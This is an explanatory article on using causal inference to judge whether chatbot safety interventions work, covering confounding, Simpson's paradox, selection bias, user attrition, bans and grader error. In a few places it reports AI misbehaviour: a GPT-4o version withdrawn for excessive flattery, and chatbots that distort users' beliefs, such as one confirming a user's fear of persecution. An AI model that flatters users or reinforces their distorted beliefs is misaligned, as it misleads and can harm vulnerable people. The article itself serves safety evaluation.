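# Estimating the effect of AI safety interventions from deployment logs and observational data

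## What does it mean for a safety intervention to have worked?

Companies that run AI chatbots regularly make changes to reduce harm, such as adding filters, rewriting usage policies, sending warnings to accounts and releasing updated models. These changes are safety interventions. The companies also keep deployment logs, which record prompts, replies, the model version, the time, the account and any safety action. Estimating an intervention's effect from these logs is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates what an action changed from what merely happened after it. Epidemiologists and economists developed most of the methods, often for drugs and policies that they could not test by experiment.

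In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that undesired replies fell by 65 to 80%, depending on the topic. Even if the replies were counted correctly, whether the update caused the drop depends on how many undesired replies the same users would have received in the same weeks without it, which no log records. Some of the drop could have happened without the update, because OpenAI had also rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks, and what people discuss with a chatbot changes from month to month.

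### Potential outcomes

Statisticians define the effect of an intervention on a single conversation as the difference between two potential outcomes. Let A = 1 if the conversation gets the intervention and A = 0 if it does not, and let Y = 1 if harm occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. Y(1) is the outcome the conversation would have with the intervention, and Y(0) is the outcome it would have without it. The effect is Y(1) − Y(0), which equals −1 if the intervention prevents a harm, +1 if it causes one and 0 if it makes no difference. The log records only one of the two outcomes, so in general even a perfect log does not reveal the effect on a single conversation.

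An intervention's average effect is easier to estimate than its effect on a single conversation. The average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], is the harm rate if every conversation got the intervention minus the harm rate if none did. A filter with an average effect of zero could still be hurting some users and protecting as many others. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of 20 heart patients, of whom ten would die if all had a transplant and ten would die if none did. The average effect is zero, but the transplant kills six patients who would otherwise have lived and saves six who would otherwise have died.

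Analysts often want the effect on the treated instead, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1], which averages only over the cases that got the intervention. For example, a router might send the riskiest 2% of conversations to a more cautious model. Harm occurs in 10% of these conversations and would have occurred in 30% without the router. In the other 98%, harm occurs 0.1% of the time whichever model answers. The effect on the treated is a fall of 20 percentage points, while the average effect over all conversations is a fall of 0.4 points. The effect on the treated is relevant to whether to keep the router. Whether to extend the cautious model to the other conversations depends instead on the effect on the untreated, which is zero in this example.

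### One reply, one conversation, one user or the whole service

To estimate "the effect of the filter", we must first specify whose outcome we are measuring, which two alternatives we are comparing and over what period. These choices define the estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated. For chatbots, the choice of unit matters at least as much as the choice of average.

The smallest unit of analysis is a single reply. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define the effect of a message as E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′)], where Y is the outcome, H is the conversation so far, and a and a′ are two possible next messages. ChatGPT's safety router works at this level. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it switches models "on a per-message basis" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The definition compares two messages after the same history, but logs rarely contain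 identical histories followed by different messages. Users also shape the history, so a hostile user and a patient one soon have different conversations with the same chatbot, and the traits that caused the difference may also affect how each user fares.

Making a chatbot's replies safer does not necessarily make its conversations safer. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. In tests without a system prompt written for teenagers, failures to keep within limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points for more than 80% of the chatbots when the teenager pushed back on an answer. An intervention that improves first answers could therefore score very well when replies are judged individually, yet do much less for conversations in which the user persists.

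Over a longer period, the natural unit of analysis is the user, who can rephrase a blocked request, come back the next day or give up. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, analyzed 412 million Facebook comments and estimated separate effects for the comment's thread and for the user who wrote it. After Facebook deleted a comment, its author broke fewer rules and also posted less. The drop in posting faded over the following weeks, but the drop in rule-breaking lasted. A researcher who looked at only the first few days would have mistaken part of the temporary drop in posting for better behavior.

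The harm rate, meaning the share of replies, conversations or users in which a defined harm occurs, also depends on the unit. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. When the unit is the whole service, the estimand compares the product's history with the launch to its history without it. This includes the effects of users leaving for a competitor and of workarounds spreading among those who stay. A regulator probably cares most about this estimand, but there is only one service to observe.

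### What randomization achieves, and what has to replace it

Suppose the company flips a coin to decide whether each user gets the filter. The two groups will then be alike on average in everything that preceded the flip, including traits that nobody logged. In the notation above, the potential outcomes are independent of A, so E[Y | A = 1] = E[Y(1)] and E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(0)]. The difference between the two observed harm rates therefore equals the average effect, apart from chance variation.

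Without the coin, the observed difference breaks into two parts:

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | A = 1] + {E[Y(0) | A = 1] − E[Y(0) | A = 0]}

The first part is the effect on the treated, and the part in braces is the gap that would have existed without the intervention. For the imaginary router, the effect is −20 points and the gap is +29.9 points, so the conversations it reroutes look 9.9 points more harmful than the rest, even though rerouting prevents two thirds of the harm in them.

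Observational work tries to remove the second part by argument. Hernán and Robins describe the usual strategy, which is to analyze the data as if a coin flip had assigned the intervention, with odds that depended only on recorded features, L. If certain conditions hold, the data determine the effect, and statisticians call the effect identified. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) lists four of these conditions.

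The most familiar condition is no unmeasured confounding. A confounder is a factor that influences both who gets the intervention and how often harm occurs. The condition requires that, among cases with the same measured covariates L, getting the intervention is independent of the potential outcomes. It fails if, for example, a reviewer warns certain accounts because of a police report that never enters the log. No statistical test can confirm the condition, because the test would require Y(0), the outcome without the intervention, for cases that got the intervention.

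Overlap requires that every kind of case has some chance of getting the intervention and some chance of not getting it: 0 < P(A = 1 | L) < 1. Software that applies a fixed rule can violate this condition. For example, a filter that blocks every prompt with a risk score above 0.9 leaves no unblocked prompts above 0.9 for comparison. If the logged score alone determines which prompts are blocked, there is no hidden confounding, but there is also no overlap. Letting people decide case by case restores overlap but brings back hidden confounding, because the log may not record all their reasons.

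The intervention also has to be defined precisely enough that everyone counted as receiving it gets the same treatment. Facebook hid some comments and deleted others, and only deletion came with a warning to the author. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that deletion reduced later rule-breaking, whereas hiding had small and statistically insignificant effects. A single estimate for "moderation" would have combined the two and described neither accurately. Chatbot treatments can also change over time. Fresh and Shin point out that two people using nominally the same chatbot get different treatments if the company updates the system or if the system carries over what it learned from earlier users.

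Finally, there must be no spillover, meaning that one user's outcome must not depend on whether another user got the intervention. The Facebook study found spillover in threads with 20 or fewer comments, where deleting one person's comment reduced later rule-breaking by the other participants. Spillover could also occur among chatbot users because they share tricks for getting past filters, even though they do not usually share a thread.

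Randomization secures only the first two conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that model updates during the study, spillovers within teams and control groups that use AI without permission can each spoil a randomized trial. Randomization also doesn't help detect a harm that nobody measures. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes a version of GPT-4o that the company withdrew because it was overly flattering. Randomized comparisons before the launch had suggested that users liked the model, but the company had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

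### Why safety changes often go without a trial

The most obvious objection to a trial is that it withholds protection from the control group. On a social platform, everyone who reads the control group's posts also goes unprotected, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues add that malicious users could exploit this gap to spread harmful content. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of a debating forum on Reddit, rejects random deletion of comments "for both practical and ethical reasons".

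Trials also face practical obstacles. A company that has just discovered a dangerous failure wants to deploy the fix everywhere that day. Determined abusers hold several accounts, so a person in the filtered group can switch to an account in the unfiltered one, which shrinks the measured difference. Trials also can't measure the effects of past changes, because a trial that starts now tests the current model on current users.

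The rarer a harm is, the larger the trial needed to show that a safeguard reduces it. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten of them gets a dangerous reply, that is 1.5 users in 10,000. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate at the 5% significance level needs about 310,000 users in each group, which the largest services could easily manage. For a harm that affects one user in a million, the same trial would need about 47 million per group, more than almost any service could enroll. Rarity can therefore justify not testing whether a safeguard prevents deaths, but it hardly justifies not testing whether the safeguard changes replies. Nor is it a reason to use observational studies instead, since they need at least as many cases.

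The ethical objection assumes that the safeguard works, which may not be true. Moderation can backfire, for instance when users who think a sanction is unfair respond by breaking more rules. A filter that cuts off a conversation about suicide might protect the user, or it might take away the only place where that person was willing to talk. If nobody knows which, the control group is not obviously worse off, and launching the filter to everyone is also an experiment, but without a comparison group.

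Platforms can run such trials. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two on the neighborhood network Nextdoor, each comparing 50,000 users who had a filter for offensive content with 50,000 who did not. In the second trial, the filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%. The average toxicity of the comments people saw also fell slightly, but nothing else changed. Users visited as often, posted as much and wrote as much offensive content as before. Without a control group, it would have been hard to tell that the filter had not changed users' behavior.

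The objection is stronger the more confident a company can reasonably be beforehand that the safeguard works. It rules out a trial in which the control group would receive instructions for making a poison, but it has little force against a trial of break reminders or of the wording of a warning. In cases between these, a company can compare two plausible safeguards or randomize only part of a rollout.

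### Bad replies and harmed people

The Nextdoor filter succeeded in hiding offensive posts but failed to change behavior, so whether it worked depends on which of these was the aim. The trials did not measure well-being, so it is unknown whether the filter made anyone feel better. Chatbot safety figures have a similar gap. OpenAI's percentages measure how often replies depart from the company's written description of desired behavior, not how many people came to harm.

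On the counterfactual comparative account, a standard philosophical definition of harm, a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) puts this definition into mathematical form. By this definition, a reply that breaks every guideline may harm nobody, because the user was a novelist or ignored it, and an approved reply can do harm if it sends a frightened person away. Harm can also build up without any single bad reply. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites research on conversations that escalate gradually in ways that checks on individual responses miss.

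A 65% fall in bad replies means a 65% fall in the harm they cause only if the remaining bad replies are, on average, as dangerous as the ones that disappeared. That may not be true, because mild failures may well be easier to train away than failures in the strange, long conversations where the worst outcomes seem most likely. If so, harm to people falls by less than 65%.

Measuring people's outcomes directly does not show whether an intervention worked if there is no suitable comparison. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) tracked the symptoms of people who used a mental health chatbot, but had no control group, and acknowledges that their improvement may reflect spontaneous remission or a placebo effect. The study compares its results with published benchmarks, such as a 12.5% rate of spontaneous remission for depressive symptoms, but those come from other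 people in other circumstances. Deployment logs, by contrast, contain millions of replies to compare but almost nothing about what happened to the users afterwards. A user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or come to harm, and the log would look the same in each case.

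## How can a raw harm rate mislead?

A raw harm rate, measured here per conversation, is not adjusted for who was talking to the chatbot or what they were talking about. Comparing raw rates can therefore make a good safety intervention look bad, or a useless one look good. This can happen even when every conversation is labeled correctly and the analyst only wants to know about the chatbot's replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

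### Simpson's paradox in a router's log

Imagine a company with a default model and a safer one. A router reads each opening message and sends most of the risky traffic to the safer model. After a month, each model has handled 100,000 conversations:

| | Ordinary conversations | Risky conversations | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default model | 90 harmful of 90,000 (0.10%) | 500 harmful of 10,000 (5.00%) | 590 harmful of 100,000 (0.59%) |
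| Safer model | 10 harmful of 20,000 (0.05%) | 2,400 harmful of 80,000 (3.00%) | 2,410 harmful of 100,000 (2.41%) |

The safer model has half the default model's harm rate in ordinary conversations and a 40% lower rate in risky ones, but its overall rate is four times as high. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, traces related observations to Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903.

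Each model's overall rate is an average of its rates in the two groups, weighted by its own mix of traffic. The default model's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.10% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%, and the safer model's is 0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 3% = 2.41%. The overall comparison therefore mostly reflects how the router divided the traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the fatality rate among recorded cases was higher in Italy than in China overall but higher in China within every age group. It also explains why a reversal requires the two mixes to differ. If both models had received the same share of risky traffic, as they would on average if a coin flip decided which model handled each request, the safer model would have had the lower overall rate too.

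Standardization makes the mixes equal on paper. The analyst picks one mix of traffic and computes the harm rate that each model would have on it:

standardized rate for model a = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = a, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Y = 1 means that harm occurred, A is the model, Z is the risk group, and the sum runs over the groups. Across both models' traffic, 55% of conversations are ordinary and 45% are risky. The safer model's standardized rate is 0.55 × 0.05% + 0.45 × 3% = 1.38%, and the default model's is 2.31%. If nothing about the conversations other than their risk group influenced both the routing and the harm, sending every conversation to the safer model instead of the default model would lower the harm rate by about 0.93 percentage points.

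The effect depends on the mix of traffic over which it is averaged. On the traffic that the safer model received, the harm rate was 2.41% and would have been 4.02% with the default model, so the effect on the treated is a fall of 1.61 percentage points. On the default model's traffic, switching to the safer model would lower the rate from 0.59% to about 0.35%, so the effect on the untreated is a fall of about 0.24 percentage points.

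Splitting by risk works here because the router used a risk group that the company recorded. When users pick the model themselves, the log may not record their reasons. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, chooses a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly. Harm rates could be skewed in the same way if cautious people preferred the model with a reputation for safety. That model's harm rate would be low partly because its users were cautious, and no column in the log would let the analyst separate their effect from the model's.

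A changing mix of topics can also mislead comparisons between months. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured "disempowerment potential" in Claude.ai conversations, meaning the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software development. If five percent of all traffic shifted from software to relationship conversations, the overall rate would rise by at least 0.35 percentage points even if the model's behaviour stayed the same. In the paper's historical data, the mix did shift towards riskier topics, but the rate also rose within topics, so the mix cannot explain the whole increase.

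A pooled figure can hide an effect without being a case of Simpson's paradox. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a language model to be less biased about one attribute affects its bias about others. The pooled results showed no spillover, but the results split by context showed that the models got worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status when the context was ambiguous. The paper invokes Simpson's paradox, which strictly requires the relationship to change in the same way in every subgroup. Damage confined to ambiguous contexts looks more like an effect that varies by context, which the pooled figure averages away. Standardizing would not reveal it, because a standardized rate is also an average, so companies should publish the group rates as well.

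### When to split the data and when not to

It would be convenient if the split figures were always the right ones, but sometimes the combined figures are right and the split ones are wrong. Which applies depends on what caused what, and Pearl works this out with causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The router example has three arrows:

Risk of opening message → Model

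Risk of opening message → Harm

Model → Harm

The model and harm are connected by two paths. Model → Harm is the effect that the company wants to know. Model ← Risk → Harm would create an association even if the two models were identical. Pearl calls this second path a back-door path because it starts with an arrow into the model. Comparing only conversations of equal risk blocks it. More generally, Pearl's back-door criterion requires that the variables the analyst holds fixed are not effects of the intervention and that together they block every back-door path.

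Now suppose the company computes the risk score from the whole conversation, after it has ended. A reply that calms the user lowers the score and a reply that eggs the user on raises it, so the model now affects the score. Splitting the conversations by this score can hide part of the model's effect or reverse its sign.

Suppose 10,000 conversations are randomly assigned to each model, so that the raw comparison is fair. In each set, 1,000 conversations come from users determined to get harmful material. With the default model, all 1,000 of these conversations escalate, along with 4,000 of the others. Harm occurs in 300 of the determined users' conversations and 200 of the others, for a harm rate of 5%. With the safer model, only the determined users' 1,000 conversations escalate, and harm occurs in 250 of them, for a rate of 2.5%. The safer model halves the harm rate and reduces harm in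 both groups of users.

If an analyst looks only at conversations with a high final score, which here means the ones that escalated, the safer model looks two and a half times as dangerous as the default model. The default model's harm rate among these conversations is 10% (500 out of 5,000), and the safer model's is 25% (250 out of 1,000). The safer model's rate is higher because it kept the milder conversations from escalating, which left only the hardest cases in its high-score group.

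Escalation in this example is a collider, a variable caused by two others, here the model and the user's determination. Holding a collider fixed creates an association between its causes even if they were independent. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Someone who knows that at least one coin landed tails, and then learns that one landed heads, can conclude that the other landed tails.

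This also explains why the router table seems paradoxical. Pearl cites a "sure-thing" theorem that an action that makes an event more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, as long as the action doesn't change the subgroups' relative sizes. Choosing a model cannot change the user's opening message, so a model that is really safer in both risk groups must be safer overall, and any raw rates to the contrary must be misleading. The theorem does not apply to groups based on the final score, because the safer model shrank the high-score group from 5,000 conversations to 1,000.

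The analyst cannot determine which situation applies with a statistical test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the data can be the same whether the third variable causes the treatment or the treatment causes the third variable. The analyst has to know how and when the company computed the score.

Studies of chatbot logs differ in when they measure a user's risk. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), which studies how users react when a chatbot refuses a request, takes the risk score from the user's first message alone, before the model has replied. Sharma and colleagues had a model rate how vulnerable each user seemed from the complete transcript. They found that higher vulnerability went with more disempowerment potential and suggested monitoring it as a warning sign, which is a reasonable use. Using this rating to compare two Claude models among equally vulnerable users would be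 a mistake, because a chatbot that has spent fifty messages confirming someone's fear of persecution may be part of the reason the person seems vulnerable.

When a router chooses a model at every message, the risk score at, say, the sixth message influences which model writes the next reply, so it is a confounder for that reply. The score is also partly a result of the five earlier replies. Estimating the effect on the next reply alone requires holding the score fixed, but doing so would remove some of the router's effect on the whole conversation.

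A score computed before the reply is usually safe to adjust for, but Pearl shows that there are exceptions. Suppose members of a test program get the safer model and also file more complaints, because they agreed to give feedback. Users interested in dangerous topics also file more complaints, because the chatbot often refuses them. If joining the program is unrelated to interest in dangerous topics, the raw comparison is fair. But among users with many past complaints, those outside the program are more likely to be interested in dangerous topics, so splitting by past complaints would make the default model look worse than it is. Adjusting for every available column can therefore introduce bias.

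### Conversations that somebody reported

Selection bias is a related problem that depends on which conversations reach the analyst. *Exploring causality from observational data* explains that bias can result when both the intervention and the outcome are associated with being in the data. Analyzing only the included cases holds a collider fixed, which can distort the estimate even for those cases. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, say that the resulting estimates are "not reflective of any causal relationship for any population".

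Conversations that users report are the most obvious selected sample. Suppose an update cuts harmful conversations from 400 a month to 200. Before the update, users report one in four, or 100. The update also makes the report button more prominent, so users now report half, which is again 100. Judged by the number of reports, a successful update looks useless. The error goes the other way if the update only makes harmful replies more polite, so that users report one in eight. The 400 harmful conversations then produce 50 reports, and the update seems to have halved the harm when it prevented none. Public incident databases have the same weakness, as do automated flags whenever the company changes the classifier or its threshold.

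Grading a random sample of all conversations, whether or not users reported them, would reveal the bias by showing what fraction of harmful conversations users report before and after the change. The sample has to be large when the harm is rare, which is why companies are tempted to study reports instead.

The historical trend in *Who's in Charge?* has this limitation because it comes from conversations on which users had given feedback. Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in these conversations, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation, so the measured rate depends on who gives feedback and when. Sharma and colleagues list a change in who gives feedback as one possible explanation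 and do not attribute the increase to any model.

Researchers who want to look back several years may have to use such data. *Position* (2025), a paper about chatbot privacy, reports that companies keep feedback data for three to ten years even if the user deletes the account, whereas Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days if the user has opted out of training. Older logs are therefore likely to contain a larger share of conversations that somebody rated or flagged.

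### Users who leave and users whom the company bans

Refusals can change which users remain to be counted. Kireyev compared conversations in which a model refused a prompt with conversations in which the same model answered a nearly identical one. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with reasonably precise estimates, a refusal reduced the chance that the user sent another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. One of those six estimates was positive, which Kireyev attributes to users who retried the refused request. The study covers only behavior within a conversation, so it does not show how many people stop using a service altogether.

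Suppose a filter refuses one request from each of 1,000 users, 100 of whom are determined to get harmful material. The filter doesn't improve later replies. If everyone came back the next week, 50 of the determined users and none of the others would get a harmful reply, a harm rate of 5% of users. If refusals drive away half of the other 900 users, the rate among those who remain is 50 out of 550, or 9.1%, and the filter seems to have nearly doubled the harm. If half of the determined users leave instead, the rate is 25 out of 950, or 2.6%, and the filter seems to have made replies safer. Kireyev's results make both patterns plausible, so the direction of the bias is hard to guess without looking at who left.

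Keeping all 1,000 users in the denominator corrects the problem. The rates of harm on this service are then 5% in the first case and 2.5% in the second, although some of those who left may have found the same material elsewhere. The company needs a list of everyone who encountered the filter and a comparable list of people who did not, with each person's prior risk. A randomized trial needs these lists too, because people can leave after random assignment. *Rethinking animal attrition in preclinical research* simulated stroke experiments in which a useless treatment had side effects and researchers lost the sickest animals. Comparing only the remaining animals could make the treatment look beneficial. Adjusting for initial stroke size brought the average estimate close to zero in all 27 scenarios. A similar adjustment works for chatbots only if the recorded risk captures whatever makes people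 both leave and come to harm.

Bans usually remove the worst users, so any other intervention that the company introduces at the same time looks more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 users have 10,000 conversations a week. Twenty abusers account for 100 harmful conversations and everyone else for 50, so the harm rate is 1.5%. The company bans 15 of the abusers and, in the same week, launches a filter that has no effect. The remaining users have 9,850 conversations, of which 75 are harmful, so the rate falls to 0.76% and the filter appears to have roughly halved it. Comparing only the accounts that were active in both weeks would show that their behavior had not changed.

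Studying only sanctioned accounts can mislead in other ways. One is regression to the mean, since companies tend to act after an account's worst week, and the account would likely improve even without a sanction. Another is immortal time bias, where analysts credit a warning with the time an account had to survive before it could get one.

Deleting banned users from the data can also distort past harm rates. *Download data and methodology*, OpenAI's description of its public dataset on ChatGPT use, says that the sample excludes content from deactivated or banned accounts. Suppose a company applied such a rule retroactively when measuring harm. If abusers had 100 harmful conversations every month, a table built in December might retain 20 from January but 90 from November, because the company has had longer to catch January's abusers. Harm would seem to rise through the year, and an intervention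 launched in the autumn would look worse than it was. Snapshots saved at the end of each month, together with the dates of all bans, would reveal the problem.

### Conversations that never enter the dataset

Deployment data often leave out whole categories of use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI. For privacy and technical reasons, their main analyses excluded users who had opted out of model improvement, Temporary Chats, business and programming products, employees' conversations and anything with an attached file. They describe their estimates as "most representative of this filtered slice". OpenAI's public usage data also omit users who give their age as under 18, whom many safety interventions exist to protect. Sharma and colleagues screened out conversations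 where the user showed malicious intent, so their figures could not be used to tell whether a safeguard stops malicious users.

An estimate of an intervention's effect from the remaining conversations can be correct for those conversations, but it is wrong for the whole service if the intervention works differently in the missing ones. Suppose an update cuts the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% in 80,000 logged conversations, but only from 3% to 2.7% in 20,000 temporary or opted-out chats that are missing from the log. The harm rate in the log falls by half, while harmful conversations across the service fall from 1,400 to 940, or by about a third. Leaving out low-risk traffic makes the measured harm rate too high. OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that its figures probably underrepresent business and technical use. If that use is as low in risk as the software conversations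 on Claude.ai, a harm rate from the same sample would be too high for the whole service.

The problem is more serious when the intervention itself drives people out of the log. If warnings prompt users to switch 200 of the 800 harmful conversations to a temporary mode, the recorded harm rate falls from 1% to 0.75% although nothing has improved. Weekly counts of temporary chats and opt-outs would give an early sign of this shift, since they would jump when the warnings began. To measure the harm itself, the company could run an automated grader on the excluded conversations and keep only the totals, if its privacy promises allow that.

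### Harmful use that moves elsewhere

People who lose an account can also open another one. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February (CP24, 2026). OpenAI's vice president for global policy told the Canadian government that the company found a second account only after the perpetrator's name became public, despite having a system for detecting repeat violators (O'Leary, 2026). An analyst who tracked only the banned account would have counted the ban as a complete success. Her letter does not describe how the person used the second account, and a single case cannot show how common such evasion is.

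Displacement makes an intervention look better than it is, by an amount that depends on which accounts and services the analyst counts. Suppose a company bans 100 accounts, each of which produces ten harmful conversations a week. Sixty of the users stop, 25 open new accounts and carry on as before, and 15 do the same with a competitor. Harm from the banned accounts falls by 100%, harm on the company's service by 75% and harm across all services by 60%. If the new accounts are in the group that the company uses for comparison, they add 250 harmful conversations a week to that group, which makes the ban look even more effective.

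Device, payment and telephone records can link some new accounts to old ones. Careful evaders avoid leaving such links, so the matches give only a minimum for displacement within the service. Measuring movement between services would require companies to pool their records of banned users, which raises privacy problems. Someone who moves to an open-weight model on a home computer leaves no record with any company.

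## Can harm be counted accurately in logs?

A company with a complete log still has to work out which conversations were harmful. Nobody can read them all, so the company gives a sample to a grader, which may be a person, a small classifier or a large language model working from a written definition of the harm. When a harm is rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the harms. An intervention can also change how often the grader makes mistakes, which can look like a change in harm.

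### Samples, test sets and graders

The share of harmful conversations in a random sample estimates the harm rate. Companies also grade test sets filled with difficult conversations, which cannot be used to estimate that rate. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on one such set, about users who may be experiencing delusions or mania, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% with the October 2025 update. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and says that error rates on it do not represent ordinary traffic. Such a set also favors the new model. If two models fail equally often but in different conversations, a test made of one model's failures will make the other look better.

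Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of harmful conversations that the grader flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it doesn't flag. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, and it depends on both the grader and how common the harm is.

### When false alarms outnumber harms

Suppose that harm occurs in 0.1% of conversations and that the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 are harmful, and the grader flags 900 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 999. More than half of its flags are wrong, even though it labels almost 99.9% of conversations correctly. The table compares this starting point with two possible results of an update:

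| Per million conversations | Harmful and flagged | Harmless but flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 900 | 999 | 1,899 (0.19%) | 47% |
| Harm halves | 450 | 1,000 | 1,450 (0.14%) | 31% |
| Harm stays the same, sensitivity falls to 60% | 600 | 999 | 1,599 (0.16%) | 38% |

When harm halves, flags fall by only 24%, because the false alarms remain. When harm stays the same but the grader catches fewer of the new model's bad replies because they look different, flags still fall by 16%. Someone who saw only the number of flags could easily mistake this for a modest reduction in harm. Conversely, if harm halved but the grader's specificity slipped from 99.9% to 99.85%, flags would rise slightly.

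OpenAI acknowledged this problem when it published its October 2025 estimates of possible psychosis or mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages). It wrote that it had to accept some false positives to get useful recall, and compared the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. At that prevalence, the grader in the table would flag about 1,090 messages per million, 90 of them correctly. OpenAI did not publish its system's sensitivity or specificity with the estimates, so readers can't tell how many false positives the estimates include or whether OpenAI corrected for them.

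Small differences between models are especially hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimates that automatic labeling would mark about 0.056% of the model's conversation turns as potential violations of the harassment policy. OpenAI had estimated about 0.047% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking. One extra false alarm per 10,000 turns would account for the whole difference, and the two estimates also came from different traffic.

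### How many conversations it takes

Even a perfect grader needs a large sample. The standard formula for comparing two harm rates, p₁ and p₂, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, gives the number of conversations per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the rate of harmful conversations from 0.1% to 0.05% takes about 47,000 conversations in each group. Roughly 47 of them would be harmful in one group and 24 in the other. With the imperfect grader from the table, the number needed per group rises to about 130,000, even if the grader's error rates stay constant. If the harm occurs in 0.01% of messages, as in OpenAI's figure, detecting a halving takes about 470,000 messages per group with perfect labels.

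The formula assumes conversations are independent, but one user's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user contributes five conversations and the correlation between them is 0.1, the number of conversations required rises from 47,000 to about 66,000.

A language model can grade 47,000 conversations cheaply, but people would need almost 1,600 hours to read them at two minutes each. Most recent statistical work is therefore on combining many machine labels with a few human ones.

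### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists met the same problem with imperfect medical tests. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction that works backwards from the share of positive results:

corrected harm rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes false alarms and the denominator scales the result up to allow for missed harms. In the first row of the table, this gives (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / 0.899 = 0.1%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to language-model graders. It estimates sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of conversations that people have also labeled. Its confidence interval allows for error in both the calibration set and the main sample.

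For rare harms, the correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. Suppose reviewers check the grader on 1,000 harmless conversations. On average it wrongly flags one of them, but there is a 37% chance that it flags none and a 26% chance that it flags two or more. If it flags none, the corrected harm rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate, and if it flags two, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) faced this problem when it used a language model to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. The model's specificity was 96.8%, so the study set the corrected share to zero whenever the model marked fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar.

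A grader can also miss most harms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes automated checks on customer-transaction agents that caught only about 20% of defects. In one setting the grader flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a harm rate from zero flags. Where it flagged one case in ten, correcting for missed defects suggested a true rate between 29% and 56%, which the paper treats only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

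Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels differently. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula, which in terms of harm is:

estimated harm rate = λ × (flag rate in the machine-graded sample) + average of (human label − λ × machine label) in the human-labeled sample

Labels are 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and λ sets how much weight the estimate gives the grader. With λ = 1, the analyst takes the grader's flag rate and subtracts the amount by which the grader overcounted harm in the human-labeled sample. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the grader is biased, as long as both samples come from the same traffic.

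The saving is modest when harm is rare. In the first row of the table, the grader makes 1,099 mistakes per million conversations and there are only 1,000 harms, so with λ = 1 the estimate is slightly noisier than one from the human labels alone. The best choice, λ ≈ 0.47, reduces the variance by about 43% if machine labels are practically unlimited, but people must still label tens of thousands of conversations. The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse. When randomly chosen human labels are used to calibrate the grader, its variance here is about 35% higher than that of simply counting the harms in those labels, according to Lee and colleagues' formula.

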